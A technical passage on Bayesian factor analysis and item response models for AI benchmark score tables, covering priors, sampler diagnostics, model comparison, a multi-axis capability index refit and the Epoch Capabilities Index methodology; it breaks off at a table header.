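θⱼ = noiseⱼ + ψⱼ

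and put a prior only on ψⱼ, the variance of the systems' lasting strengths and weaknesses on that benchmark. Even if ψⱼ is close to zero, θⱼ cannot be. The binomial model described earlier does something similar automatically, although it uses the larger noise estimate. The size of ψⱼ is still uncertain, so the analyst still needs a prior for it.

### Borrowing loadings from larger score tables

Priors for the loadings can come from score tables that cover many systems. Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests had an average loading of 0.81 on the general factor. Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 corresponds to a loading of about 0.89 if all the loadings are equal. A normal prior with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 covers both values and allows for benchmarks with lower loadings.

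These loadings may not apply to a small sample of frontier systems. Large leaderboards mostly list open-weight systems, whose weights anyone can download, and their wide range of capability inflates the correlations, as described earlier. Among frontier systems with half that spread in capability, a standardised loading of 0.9 falls to 0.72. A benchmark that separates small systems from large ones may also be too easy to separate the best ones, and its loading at the frontier would then be near zero.

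The analyst can correct for the narrower range by measuring capability in the larger population's units. The loading stays at 0.9 and the residual variance at 0.19, but the frontier systems' capabilities get a prior variance of 0.25 instead of 1. This assumes that a given rise in capability raises the score by as much at the frontier as elsewhere. That is more plausible than assuming equal correlations, though it fails when scores are near the benchmark's maximum. Leaderboards also contain many related models, so the analyst should make the prior wider than the published standard errors suggest.

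Lockhart (2019), in *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors*, shows that many independent priors together amount to a strong claim about the average. An analyst who gives each benchmark its own independent prior makes such a claim, probably without meaning to. For example, if eight loadings have independent priors with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.07, which implies that the average loading is almost certainly between 0.66 and 0.94.

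Lockhart recommends a hierarchical prior, which draws the individual parameters from a common distribution whose mean is unknown. Suppose the common mean has a prior with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.15, and each loading varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.13. Each loading still has a standard deviation of about 0.2, but the 95% range for the average loading is now 0.49 to 1.11. Evidence that some loadings are low also lowers the estimates for the others. Epoch AI's capability index also uses hierarchical priors.

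Independent priors can also lead an analyst to choose the wrong model. In Lockhart's example, many groups have slightly different means, but the independent priors imply much larger differences. The Bayes factor then favours an incorrect model in which every mean is zero, and adding more groups makes it favour that model more strongly. Similarly, an analyst who compares a one-factor model with a bifactor model could wrongly choose the one-factor model if the priors on the narrower factors' loadings are too wide.

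### Which way is up

Reversing the sign of every loading and every capability leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Without further information, the posterior therefore has two mirror-image halves, and the best system ranks last in one of them.

Analysts often fix the factor's direction by allowing only positive loadings. *Opaque prior distributions in Bayesian latent variable models* (Merkle, Ariyo and colleagues, 2023) advises against this. If the factor's variance is fixed at 1, restricting the sign of one loading is enough. Forcing all eight to be positive would hide a benchmark that is unrelated to general capability or that more capable systems do worse on. It is better to restrict the sign of the loading for one benchmark that clearly measures capability, or to let the signs flip during sampling and align them afterwards. A prior that one particular system is more capable than another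 also fixes the direction.

Many analysts fix one loading at 1 instead of fixing the factor's variance. For that case, Merkle and colleagues suggest a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for the other loadings. Under this prior, each of the other loadings is probably positive too, with about a 2% chance of being negative.

### Small loadings on other factors

If a model has several factors, the analyst must also decide how to handle cross-loadings, which are a benchmark's loadings on factors it is not supposed to measure. A CFA fixes them at zero. Muthén and Asparouhov (2011), in *Bayesian SEM*, point out that this amounts to a prior with mean zero and variance zero, and that few analysts are that certain. They suggest a normal prior with mean zero and variance 0.01, which puts 95% of the probability between −0.2 and 0.2.

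This prior allows small departures from the plan while preserving the meaning of the factors. Maximum likelihood cannot estimate all the cross-loadings at once, because many combinations would fit equally well. The prior adds the information needed to choose among them, unless it is too wide. A variance of 0.08 allows cross-loadings of up to about 0.55, nearly as large as a main loading, and with still larger variances the sampler eventually fails to converge. These values assume standardised scores, because a loading of 0.2 would be negligible on a benchmark measured in percentage points.

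Muthén and Asparouhov treat residual correlations in the same way, allowing all of them to differ slightly from zero. This would suit a one-factor model in which coding and long-document tasks share something beyond general capability. In both cases, the analyst can identify which restrictions to relax by checking which credible intervals exclude zero. With conventional diagnostics, the analyst makes one change at a time, and a long series of such changes can fit noise.

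That diagnostic needs more than six systems. Suppose the scores alone give a cross-loading of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.4. Combining this estimate with the prior gives 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The benchmark could be in the wrong group, as HellaSwag seemed to be in Ilić and Gignac's model, and the analyst would see nothing unusual. Merkle and colleagues also cite evidence that small-variance priors can mask misfit in other parts of a model. The comment *Hopes and cautions in implementing Bayesian structural equation modeling* recognises the method's benefits but adds that it demands more expertise from its users.

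### Simulating score tables from the prior

A prior can look reasonable for each parameter and still imply absurd scores. A prior predictive check looks for this before the analyst uses the real scores. *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science* (2019) describes the procedure, which for a score table has four steps:

1. Draw a value for each intercept, loading and residual variance from its prior.
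2. Draw a capability for each of the six systems.
3. Use these values to simulate a complete score table.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the simulated tables with what is already known about benchmarks.

The default priors in the R package blavaan show why informative priors are worth setting. Merkle and colleagues list a normal prior for loadings with mean zero and variance 100, and a prior for the residual standard deviation with a mean of 2. If these were applied to eight standardised benchmarks, every pair would correlate positively in the model only when all the loadings had the same sign, which happens in one prior draw out of 128. Yet every pair of Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlated positively. In slightly more than half of the draws, the factor would explain over 95% of a given benchmark's variance, so these supposedly uninformative priors make results close to a Heywood case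 likely.

The check can also reveal a poor choice of scale. If a benchmark has an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 10 points, a linear model gives each simulated score a 7% chance of exceeding 100%, and about a third of simulated tables would have at least one impossible score in that column. Log-odds prevent this, but a wide prior on log-odds can favor extreme scores. A normal prior with standard deviation 10 for a benchmark's average log-odds puts 70% of its probability on averages below 2% or above 98%. A standard deviation of 1.5 puts 95% of the probability between 5% and 95%.

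When the simulated tables are absurd, the analyst changes the prior and repeats the check. The prior should make extreme tables rare but still allow surprising ones. A prior that never produced a weak correlation between two benchmarks, for example, would be too narrow. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that the check uses simulated data, so the analyst can improve the model without using the observed scores twice. The analyst loses that advantage by adjusting the prior until the simulations resemble the six real rows. Comparing the simulations with older leaderboards is safer.

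*Bayesian Workflow* also recommends joint priors, which link parameters together, because independent priors may never give sensible simulations. For standardised scores, the squared loading and the residual variance should add up to 1. Independent priors don't enforce this. For example, a loading of 1.1 and a residual variance of 0.5 give a total variance of 1.71. The analyst can instead put a prior on the share of variance that the factor explains and calculate both parameters from it. Keeping that share between 0 and 1 rules out a negative residual variance, but the prior must still make shares very close to 1 unlikely.

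The prior that the software uses may also differ from the one the analyst wrote down. Merkle and colleagues gave each of six residual correlations in a well-known political science model a uniform prior between −1 and 1. They then drew 100,000 sets of correlations and found that 57,818 were mathematically impossible combinations. Some programs reject such draws and continue sampling, which leaves a prior more concentrated near zero. An analyst who simulates from the stated prior is then checking the wrong model. Having the fitting software itself sample from the prior, with the data left out, avoids this problem.

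### Penalised likelihood

An analyst who does not want a full Bayesian model can add a penalty to the maximum likelihood calculation. The program then maximises the log-likelihood plus a term that becomes hugely negative as any residual variance approaches zero. Kei Hirose and colleagues proposed one such term in 2011, which for standardised scores is

−(ρn/2) × (1/θ₁ + … + 1/θₚ)

where ρ sets the strength. This is closely related to the inverse-gamma prior, whose logarithm includes the term −b/θ. In effect, the penalty uses b = ρn/2. An older penalty by Hirotugu Akaike replaces each 1/θⱼ with λⱼ²/θⱼ.

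Sterzinger and colleagues give what they believe is the first proof that these two penalties prevent Heywood cases. Their theorem requires a penalty that is continuous, has an upper limit, and falls to minus infinity when a residual variance goes to zero while Σ remains invertible. A best estimate then always exists, and all its residual variances are positive. The proof doesn't assume that the factor model is correct.

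The theorem assumes that the sample covariance matrix has full rank. With six systems, that is possible for at most five benchmarks, so the theorem does not cover the eight-benchmark table, though the penalties may still work there.

Preventing Heywood cases is also not enough to make the estimates good. With ρ fixed at 1, as Hirose and colleagues set it, the penalty grows in step with the number of systems, so more data never outweigh it. Sterzinger and colleagues instead let it fade by setting ρ = 2√(2/n³), and call the result maximum softly penalised likelihood. The difference is easy to see in the earlier example with known capabilities, where the residuals alone give a variance of 0.01:

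| Systems | Inverse-gamma prior (posterior mean) | Soft penalty | Penalty with ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.073 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 1.01 |

The fixed penalty gives a residual variance larger than the benchmark's total variance with any number of systems. The soft penalty's name describes its behavior in large samples. It has almost no effect with 100 systems, but with six it is stronger than the inverse-gamma prior.

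Sterzinger and colleagues' simulations show the same bias in full factor models. They drew 1,000 data sets for each setting, using three factors and samples of 50, 100 and 400. Maximum likelihood often produced Heywood cases, and both kinds of penalty almost eliminated them. But estimates using the penalties with ρ = 1 consistently understated how much the factors contributed to the variances and covariances. Estimates using the soft penalties had the smallest bias or close to it.

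Strong penalties also led to real factors being missed. In one setting with two strong factors and one weak one, BIC with ρ = 1 selected one factor in every sample of 50 and two in every sample of 5,000. With soft penalties or ordinary maximum likelihood, BIC selected all three in every sample of 5,000 but almost never in samples of 50.

A soft penalty can give a believable estimate even when the model is doubtful. One of the real data sets has 421 observations on nine tests. With two factors, maximum likelihood gives the first test a communality of 14.1, a Heywood case because the maximum possible is 1. The soft penalties reduce it to 0.88. With one factor, there is no Heywood case and the communality is 0.66. BIC prefers the one-factor model, while AIC prefers two factors. An analyst who saw only the 0.88 would not know that the second factor was in question.

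For a table of six systems, the Bayesian model has a practical advantage over penalised likelihood. Penalised likelihood gives a single best estimate, and its error bars rely on large-sample theory. The smallest sample in these simulations was 50. A posterior shows the remaining uncertainty directly, though with six systems its width also depends on the prior. The analyst should therefore fit the model with at least two defensible priors and report how much the ranking and the credible intervals change.

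## Fitting the model and checking that it gives one answer

Once the analyst has chosen a model and its priors, MCMC software produces draws that approximate the posterior. These draws can be misleading if the sampler has explored only part of the posterior, or if the posterior contains several different solutions, because the average of those solutions describes none of them.

### Fixing the scale and the sign

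Setting the variance of capability to 1 fixes the scale but leaves the two mirror-image solutions described earlier. Suppose system F has a capability of 1.2 in one solution and −1.2 in the other. If half the sampler's draws come from each solution, F's draws average zero, and so do those of every other system.

*Efficient Bayesian Structural Equation Modeling in Stan* (2020) describes a common remedy. The sampler moves freely between the mirror-image solutions, and the analyst chooses one benchmark as a reference. If that benchmark's loading is negative in a draw, the software reverses the signs of the loadings and of the regression coefficients and covariances that go with them. The factor scores must change sign too. The reference benchmark's loading needs to be well away from zero, because if it could as easily be −0.05 as 0.05, noise determines which draws the software reverses.

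Models with several factors have more equivalent versions because the factors can also swap places. Three factors have 48 combinations of order and sign, and four have 384. If every benchmark may load on every factor, the factors can also rotate into one another. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras point out in *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) that averages and credible intervals for the loadings then become meaningless, although predictions of scores remain valid. They fix this by rotating each draw so that each benchmark loads mainly on one factor, then reordering the factors and correcting their signs to match a common reference.

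### Running several chains

A chain is one run of the sampler from one starting point. A single chain can look perfectly stable because it is stuck. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, therefore recommend at least four chains with widely different starting points. After discarding the early draws of each chain, the analyst compares the chains using R-hat:

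R̂ = √( ((N − 1)/N × W + B/N) / W )

W is the average variance within a chain, B/N is the variance of the chain means, and N is the number of draws per chain. Software first cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain shows up as a difference between the means of its two halves.

Suppose four chains of 1,000 draws estimate the capability of system F, each with a standard deviation of 0.24. If two chains centre on 1.0 and two on 1.6, R-hat is about 1.67. If all four centre on the same value, it is close to 1. Analysts used to accept values up to 1.1, which allows the means of the half-chains to vary by almost half a posterior standard deviation. Vehtari and colleagues recommend a limit of 1.01, which reduces that variation to about 0.15 standard deviations.

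The older version of R-hat also missed some failures. In one simulation, one of four chains had only a third of the variance of the others, as if it had never reached the tails, and R-hat stayed well under 1.1. The improved version replaces the draws with ranks and also compares the chains on how far their draws lie from the median.

Successive draws resemble each other, so 4,000 draws contain less information than 4,000 independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) is the equivalent number of independent draws. The limited number of draws adds an error to the posterior mean, equal to the posterior standard deviation divided by √ESS. With a standard deviation of 0.24 and an ESS of 400, the minimum that Vehtari and colleagues recommend, this error is 0.012. They also recommend computing a separate ESS for the tails, because the ends of a 95% interval depend on few draws.

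Effective sample size (ESS) measures the number of posterior draws, adjusted for their correlation, and not the number of AI systems. Running the sampler longer calculates more exactly what the six systems and the prior imply, but it cannot narrow the credible interval.

Divergent steps are the third warning sign. Most current software uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameter values as the position of a ball rolling over a surface and calculates its path in small steps. A step diverges when the surface curves too sharply for the step size and the calculated path ends up far from the true one. Even a few divergent steps matter if they cluster in one region, because the sampler may be missing that region.

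A common cause is a funnel. In the binomial model described earlier, each system has a particular strength or weakness on each benchmark, and these have a common standard deviation. When that standard deviation is close to zero, all six values must be as well, so the sampler has to enter a very narrow space. Smaller steps can help, and rewriting each value as the standard deviation multiplied by a standard normal variable usually removes the funnel.

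| Sign of trouble | Usual meaning | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chains at mirror-image values | The sign is not fixed | Align the signs |
| Each chain stable, but at its own level | Several separate solutions | Compare the solutions before averaging |
| Chains drift | Run too short, or prior too wide | Run longer, reconsider the prior |
| R-hat near 1 but ESS below 400 | The sampler moves slowly | Run longer or rewrite the model |
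| Divergent steps where a variance is small | A funnel or a Heywood case | Plot the variance, rewrite the model |

*Regularizing threshold priors with sparse response patterns in Bayesian factor analysis* (2023) compared priors of different widths on questionnaires with fixed answer categories. When respondents hardly ever chose one of the categories on even a single question, the chains converged well with a narrow prior and poorly with an extremely wide one. A benchmark on which every system scores near zero could cause the same problem.

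All these diagnostics can look satisfactory even when the sampler has missed part of a funnel. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, recommends simulation-based calibration for such models. The analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates a score table from those values, fits the model to the table, and repeats the process many times. If the sampler works, the posteriors recover the original values without systematic error.

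Sign reversals can make this test fail even when there is no real problem with the model. Merkle and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets with wide priors on the loadings and plotted the estimated loadings against the true ones. The points formed a V or an X instead of a diagonal line, because the software often estimated the right size with the wrong sign. When they used priors that made positive loadings far more likely, the points gathered around the diagonal.

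### A second peak near zero

A prior that allows only positive values rules out a negative residual variance, but a Heywood case can still appear as a second peak in the posterior, close to zero. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras warn that this may happen often.

The inverse-gamma prior can give the posterior two peaks. The prior's density peaks at *b*/(*a* + 1), where *a* is the shape and *b* is the scale. With a shape of 1.1 and a mean of 0.20, *b* is 0.02 and the peak is at about 0.01. The likelihood is nearly flat close to zero, because the factor can coincide with one benchmark, so the prior's peak carries over into the posterior. The scores may produce another peak at, say, 0.25. Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues therefore warn against combining a small shape with a fixed scale. With a shape of 2.5 and the same mean, the prior peaks at 0.09 and the two peaks are more likely to merge.

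A table of posterior means hides the problem. If 30% of the draws are near 0.01 and 70% are near 0.25, the mean is 0.18, which describes neither group. Three plots reveal it:

- A histogram of the logarithm of the residual variance shows a separate hump on the left. On an ordinary scale, the values 0.001 and 0.01 may fall into the same bar.
- A trace plot, which shows the draws in order, has long stretches near zero, or one chain that never leaves it.
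- In the draws near zero, a plot of factor scores against the benchmark's own scores forms an almost perfect line.

Any of the eight benchmarks can have such a peak, so different chains may get stuck at different peaks. In the invented table, system F would rank first in a chain where the factor coincides with maths, and system E would rank first in one where it coincides with recall.

Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras quote a textbook's view that a residual variance of zero is not contradictory, because it would mean that the factor explains all the variation. But if each system took a benchmark only once, the benchmark's residual variance can't be zero, because scores vary between reruns. Building this rerun variance into the model, as described earlier, removes the part of the peak that lies below that variance.

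### Chains that settle on different solutions

When chains settle on different solutions, the share of chains that find a solution is not its posterior probability. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020) argue in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations* that pooling all the draws with equal weights has no general justification, and that the result can depend strongly on where the chains started. In one of their examples, four of eight chains were stuck in the wrong solution with 30 data points, although that solution's probability goes to zero as the number of data points grows.

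The correct weights are hard to calculate because they depend on the total probability around each peak. Yao and colleagues propose stacking instead, which sets the weights to give the best predictions of left-out data. This improves prediction, but the result is not the Bayesian posterior. Stacking also cannot distinguish between solutions that predict the data equally well.

### Four axes and ten runs

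A refit of Epoch AI's capability index shows how much these problems can matter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the index as combining item response theory with Bayesian modelling. The index gives each system one number, but in September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version that gives each system four numbers. The lab had added human results and found that one number could not describe both people and AI systems. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles but near chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI systems do the opposite.

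The lab's model gives each test-taker four abilities. A test-taker is either an AI system at one reasoning setting or one of nine human tiers, which range from average humans to committees of domain experts. Each benchmark has a positive loading on each ability, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. An S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing converts the weighted sum of abilities into an expected score, and the observed score varies around it with beta-distributed noise.

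The score table is only 6% full, with about six scores per test-taker. The lab tried to compensate with two priors. The first ranks some of the human tiers on every ability. For example, domain experts must rank no lower than skilled generalists, and a committee no lower than any of its members. Under the second, each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, tends to improve on the previous one, and the improvement tends to be larger when more time has passed. The scores can override this second prior.

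The lab compared five fits. The last column shows how much worse each one predicted left-out scores than the final version did, with standard errors:

| Model | Runs | Divergent steps | Sets of axes found | Predictive score relative to final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One axis | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
| Four axes, neither prior | 12 | 778 | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four axes, human ordering only | 12 | 80 | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
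| Four axes, both priors | 10 | 37 | 1 | 0 |
| Three axes, both priors | 12 | 12 | 2 | −191 ± 14 |

Ranking the human tiers cut the number of divergent steps by 90%, but the runs still split between two sets of axes and the predictions did not improve. After the expected improvement within families was added, all the runs converged on the same four axes. The lab named these fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks that a system carries out by itself), and legacy question answering.

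The predictive score sums the log probabilities that the model gives to each benchmark score when fitted to the others. An advantage of 107 is almost six standard errors, so the family prior seems to contain real information. The advantage of 1,000 over the one-axis model is harder to interpret because that model had to fit every benchmark, including the puzzles that are easy for humans. The lab leaves those puzzles out of its own one-axis index because a single axis cannot fit them.

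Even the final version of the model did not give one answer. Four of the ten runs placed the human tiers an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence than the other six did. On the agentic axis, these four runs also placed nine small AI systems from 2023–2024 lower and nine older ones from 2022–2023 higher. The positions of the frontier systems did not change. Both groups of runs fit the scores equally well.

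The forecasts depend on the human tiers, so they changed too. The lab extended the recent trend of the best systems to estimate when they would reach each tier:

| Axis | Six runs | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Frontier already likely above average humans, level with domain experts by spring 2027 and past top performers by mid-2028 | Frontier still below average humans |
| Agentic capabilities | Frontier level with skilled generalists around September 2026 and past committees of experts by mid-2027 | Frontier soon past every human tier |

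The lab uses the six runs for its headline dates and puts the other four in an appendix. But reaching a solution in six of ten runs does not give it a 60% probability. Both solutions fit equally well, so stacking would not give a reason to prefer one either, and the lab should give the two sets of dates similar prominence.

The lab also reports that its predictive intervals are too wide. For each score, it calculated the share of the model's predictive distribution that lay below the observed value. These shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but too many were near the middle. Wide intervals could explain this, but *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) describes another possible cause. If the observed score was used to fit the model, it pulls the prediction towards itself and the share towards one half. The lab does not mention leaving scores out for this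 check, and with about six scores to estimate four abilities, the pull could be strong.

Agreement between runs can come from the prior. All three four-axis fits used the same scores, which did not determine the axes until the lab added its assumption about families. Diagnostics such as R-hat test whether the chains explored the same posterior, so they would look excellent even if the analyst removed all the scores and sampled from a well-behaved prior alone.

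Something close to this happened on the fourth axis, where no frontier system has been tested on any of the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly. The positions of recent systems therefore come from the prior, so the lab made no forecasts for that axis. On the other axes, the family prior still builds some improvement over time into the trend. The lab limits this effect by using mainly systems whose abilities it could estimate precisely.

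### Refitting with narrower and wider priors

The direct way to find out how much the prior contributes is to change it. The analyst refits the model with priors half as wide and twice as wide, keeping the scores the same, and tabulates what moves. The table should include the loadings, the residual variances and the gaps between neighbouring systems, each with its interval. These are simplified calculations for six systems:

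| Quantity | Half as wide | Original prior | Twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of maths and recall (95% interval) | 0.80 (0.67 to 0.88) | 0.82 (0.56 to 0.93) | 0.86 (0.43 to 0.97) |
| A loading that the scores alone put at 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Probability that F is more capable than E | 99.4% | 96.2% | 88.9% |

The first row continues the earlier example with a prior centred on 0.79. The estimate hardly moves, but the interval becomes more than twice as wide, so a table of estimates alone would not show the prior's influence. The second row uses the loading prior suggested earlier, with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2, and assumes a standard error of 0.18 for the scores alone.

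In the last row, the residual variances of all eight benchmarks are fixed at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, which are the means of an inverse-gamma prior with its scale halved, unchanged or doubled. Fixing them somewhat exaggerates the effect of changing the scale, because in a full fit the scores would also inform the residual variances. F stays ahead of E at all three values, but the chance that this order is wrong rises from 0.6% to about 11%.

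This check is needed even when the diagnostics are good. *When Respondents Are Scarce* (2026) fitted one questionnaire model under a weak prior and under an informative prior derived with a language model. The lowest ESS was 1,899 with the weak prior and 3,049 with the informative one, both far above 400. Yet the average main loading was 1.06 with the weak prior and 0.74 with the informative one, and its posterior standard deviation fell from 0.17 to 0.06. The weak prior had let the main loadings and cross-loadings trade off against each other.

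*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues, 2021) describes a quicker version that needs no refitting. It raises the prior to a power α and reweights the existing draws to match. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α. In the paper's example, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2.5, and the data give an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 1. The posterior mean is 4.3. It rises to 4.6 when α is 0.5 and falls to 3.8 when α is 2.

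The same method can strengthen or weaken the likelihood, which is like having more or fewer observations. If the posterior changes when either the prior or the likelihood is scaled, the prior and the data may conflict. If it changes only when the prior is scaled, the data probably contain little information about that parameter. Reweighting is reliable only for small changes. Halving a normal prior's width corresponds to α = 4, which is too large a change, so the full check still requires new fits. With hierarchical priors, the analyst should scale only the top level, because scaling every level can count the change twice.

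Kallioinen and colleagues caution against adjusting priors until the sensitivity warnings disappear. Some sensitivity is unavoidable with six systems, and narrowing the prior to silence the warnings only hides it.

### Simulating the score table again

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could have produced the observed scores. The analyst takes many draws from the posterior, simulates a score table from each, and compares these tables with the real one. *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) discusses how to plot such comparisons and warns that some popular plots can be useless or misleading.

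The choice of what to compare matters more than the number of simulations. Each benchmark has its own intercept, so the model will reproduce the average scores almost automatically. The largest correlation between any two benchmarks is a better test, because a one-factor model allows no extra similarity between particular pairs. In the invented table, the largest correlation is 0.998, between science and terminal use. If every loading were 0.9, fewer than 1% of tables with six systems would contain a correlation that high. If every loading were 0.97, up to about 10% could. The posterior covers both possibilities, so the check would give some reason to doubt the model but wouldn't prove it wrong.

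The check is also too lenient because it uses the same scores to fit and test the model. Each system's factor score has already been fitted to that system's results, so a poor model can still reproduce them, which makes a bad result more informative than a good one. Tesso and Vehtari note that the check's p-values tend to gather around one half even when the model is correct.

### Leaving out a score or a system

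Leave-one-out comparison judges each model by how well it predicts each observation from the others, so no observation is used to predict itself. With a score table, the analyst must decide whether to leave out one score or one whole system at a time. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018) show in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* that the two versions can favour different models.

Leaving out a single score tests how well the model predicts a missing score for a system that has other results, while leaving out a whole system tests how well the model would describe a new one. The lab's gain of 107 comes from the single-score test, so it does not show that the four axes would suit a system outside the table. Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh recommend the whole-system test by default. Users of JAGS and Stan typically get the single-score test, while blavaan and Mplus give the whole-system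 test.

With only six systems, leaving one out removes a sixth of the data, and one unusual system can decide the comparison. Suppose a bifactor model predicts five systems slightly better than a one-factor model does, by 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 in log probability, but predicts the sixth worse by 3.0. The differences sum to −1.2, which favours the one-factor model only because of the sixth system. The standard error of this sum is 3.4, and that estimate is itself unreliable because it is based on six differences.

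Software usually approximates leave-one-out results by reweighting the draws from the full fit. This approximation becomes unreliable when a single observation has a large influence, as each system does in a small table. The lab left the unreliable cases out of its comparisons. With them included, the difference between four axes and one would have been about 1,460 instead of 1,000.

For six systems, it is better to refit the model six times, leaving out a different system each time. Each refit needs several chains, because removing data can move, merge or create solutions, as Yao and colleagues point out. The analyst should then list each system's contribution separately, so that readers can see whether the preferred model depends on one of them.

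## Placing a new system on a scale built from many others

When an evaluator has six systems and no other data, much of the uncertainty about each system's capability comes from the loadings, which measure how quickly each benchmark's scores rise with capability. The evaluator can often estimate the loadings and the difficulty of each benchmark using results from many older systems on the same benchmarks. The evaluator then only has to estimate the new system's position on the scale.

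The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), called Epoch AI's capability index in earlier sections, is a scale of this kind. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, though each system has been run in full on only a few of them.

### Linking benchmarks through shared results

The index applies the item response curve described earlier to whole benchmarks. If C is a system's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, a score of p implies

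C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.10, and one system has scores on both. It scores 90% on the old benchmark, which puts it 22 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 20% on the new one, which puts it 14 points below. The new benchmark is therefore 36 points harder. If a second system scores 50% on the old benchmark and a third scores 50% on the new one, the third is 36 points more capable than the second, even though they share no benchmark.

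Linking benchmarks on a common scale lets an evaluator compare systems released years apart, even when the older systems would score zero on today's tests and the newer ones would get nearly full marks on the old tests. In practice, a program estimates the systems' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together, so the link between two benchmarks uses the scores of every system tested on both.

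### The original fit

Ho, Denain and colleagues described the first version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). They used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs, and excluded systems with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. They chose the parameter values that minimised the squared differences between predicted and actual scores plus a small penalty on large values, which acts like a weak prior.

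As in a factor model, the scores alone do not determine the scale, so Ho and colleagues set the slope of WinoGrande, the commonsense test, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scored 2.65.

The single scale predicted scores fairly well. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most systems score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

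To express uncertainty, they moved one system's capability away from its best estimate until the loss, which the fit minimises, had risen by 5%, and used the distance moved as the error bar. These bars show which systems' capabilities the data constrain most tightly, but they have no stated probability of containing the true value.

The number of standard errors the bars represent also depends on the size of the table. In ordinary least squares, moving one parameter by z standard errors, with the others held fixed, raises the sum of squared errors by z² times the residual variance. Here the minimum of that sum is about 1,071 times the residual variance (1,324 scores minus 253 unknowns), so a 5% rise corresponds to a z² of about 54, or roughly seven standard errors. In a table a tenth as large, the same rule would give bars of about two standard errors.

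### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, give two reasons: better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between systems. The curve is the same as before, but each score now follows a beta distribution around it, with

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. Each benchmark has its own σ. This noise plays the part of the residual variance in a factor model.

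Epoch AI sets these priors on a raw scale, before converting to index points:

| Unknown | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability of each system | Flat between −50 and 50 |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Flat between −50 and 50, with all difficulties adding up to zero |
| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal around a typical value of 1, with a spread learned from the data |
| Noise of each benchmark | Log-normal, with both the typical value and the spread learned from the data |

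The priors on slope and noise are hierarchical. The spread of the slopes is learned, with a prior centred at 0.5. At that value, 95% of slopes should lie between about 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical slope. The log-normal density also falls to zero as the noise approaches zero, which guards against the equivalent of a Heywood case.

The flat prior on capability does not pull a new system's estimate towards what its developer or release date would suggest, but it also doesn't help when the scores are uninformative. If a system scored close to 100% on every benchmark, the scores would give little indication of how far its capability exceeded the benchmarks' difficulty. Epoch AI therefore includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A benchmark measures capability most precisely when a system scores 50%, and the error bar for a score between 10% and 90% is at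 most 1.7 times as wide. For systems that qualify, Epoch AI uses all the scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

After fitting, Epoch AI rescales and shifts every posterior draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. These two systems therefore have no error bars, though they are no better measured than their neighbours. The other systems' intervals describe their positions relative to these two anchors, so they include the anchors' uncertainty. For example, if the raw distance between the anchors is off by 5%, the distance from GPT-5 to a system 24 points above it is off by 1.2 points.

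Intervals tend to widen away from the anchors, partly because the anchors are fixed. In a table that Epoch AI compiled before the switch, the 90% interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (149.6), 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 (162.5), and 17.8 points for LLaMA-7B (96.0), an early open-weight system.

### How precisely a few benchmarks place a system

A benchmark works like a sensor with a limited range. It registers small differences between systems near its own difficulty and almost none between systems far above or below it. The error in capability is the noise in the score divided by the steepness of the curve at that point, αμ(1 − μ), which gives

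standard deviation of C = 2σ / (α√(μ(1 − μ)))

Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. The table uses an assumed noise of 0.10 for both, which is the centre of Epoch AI's prior for a typical benchmark. Each ± value is one standard deviation, so a 90% interval extends 1.64 times as far.

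| Capability | Expected ARC-AGI score | ARC-AGI alone | Expected WeirdML score | WeirdML alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
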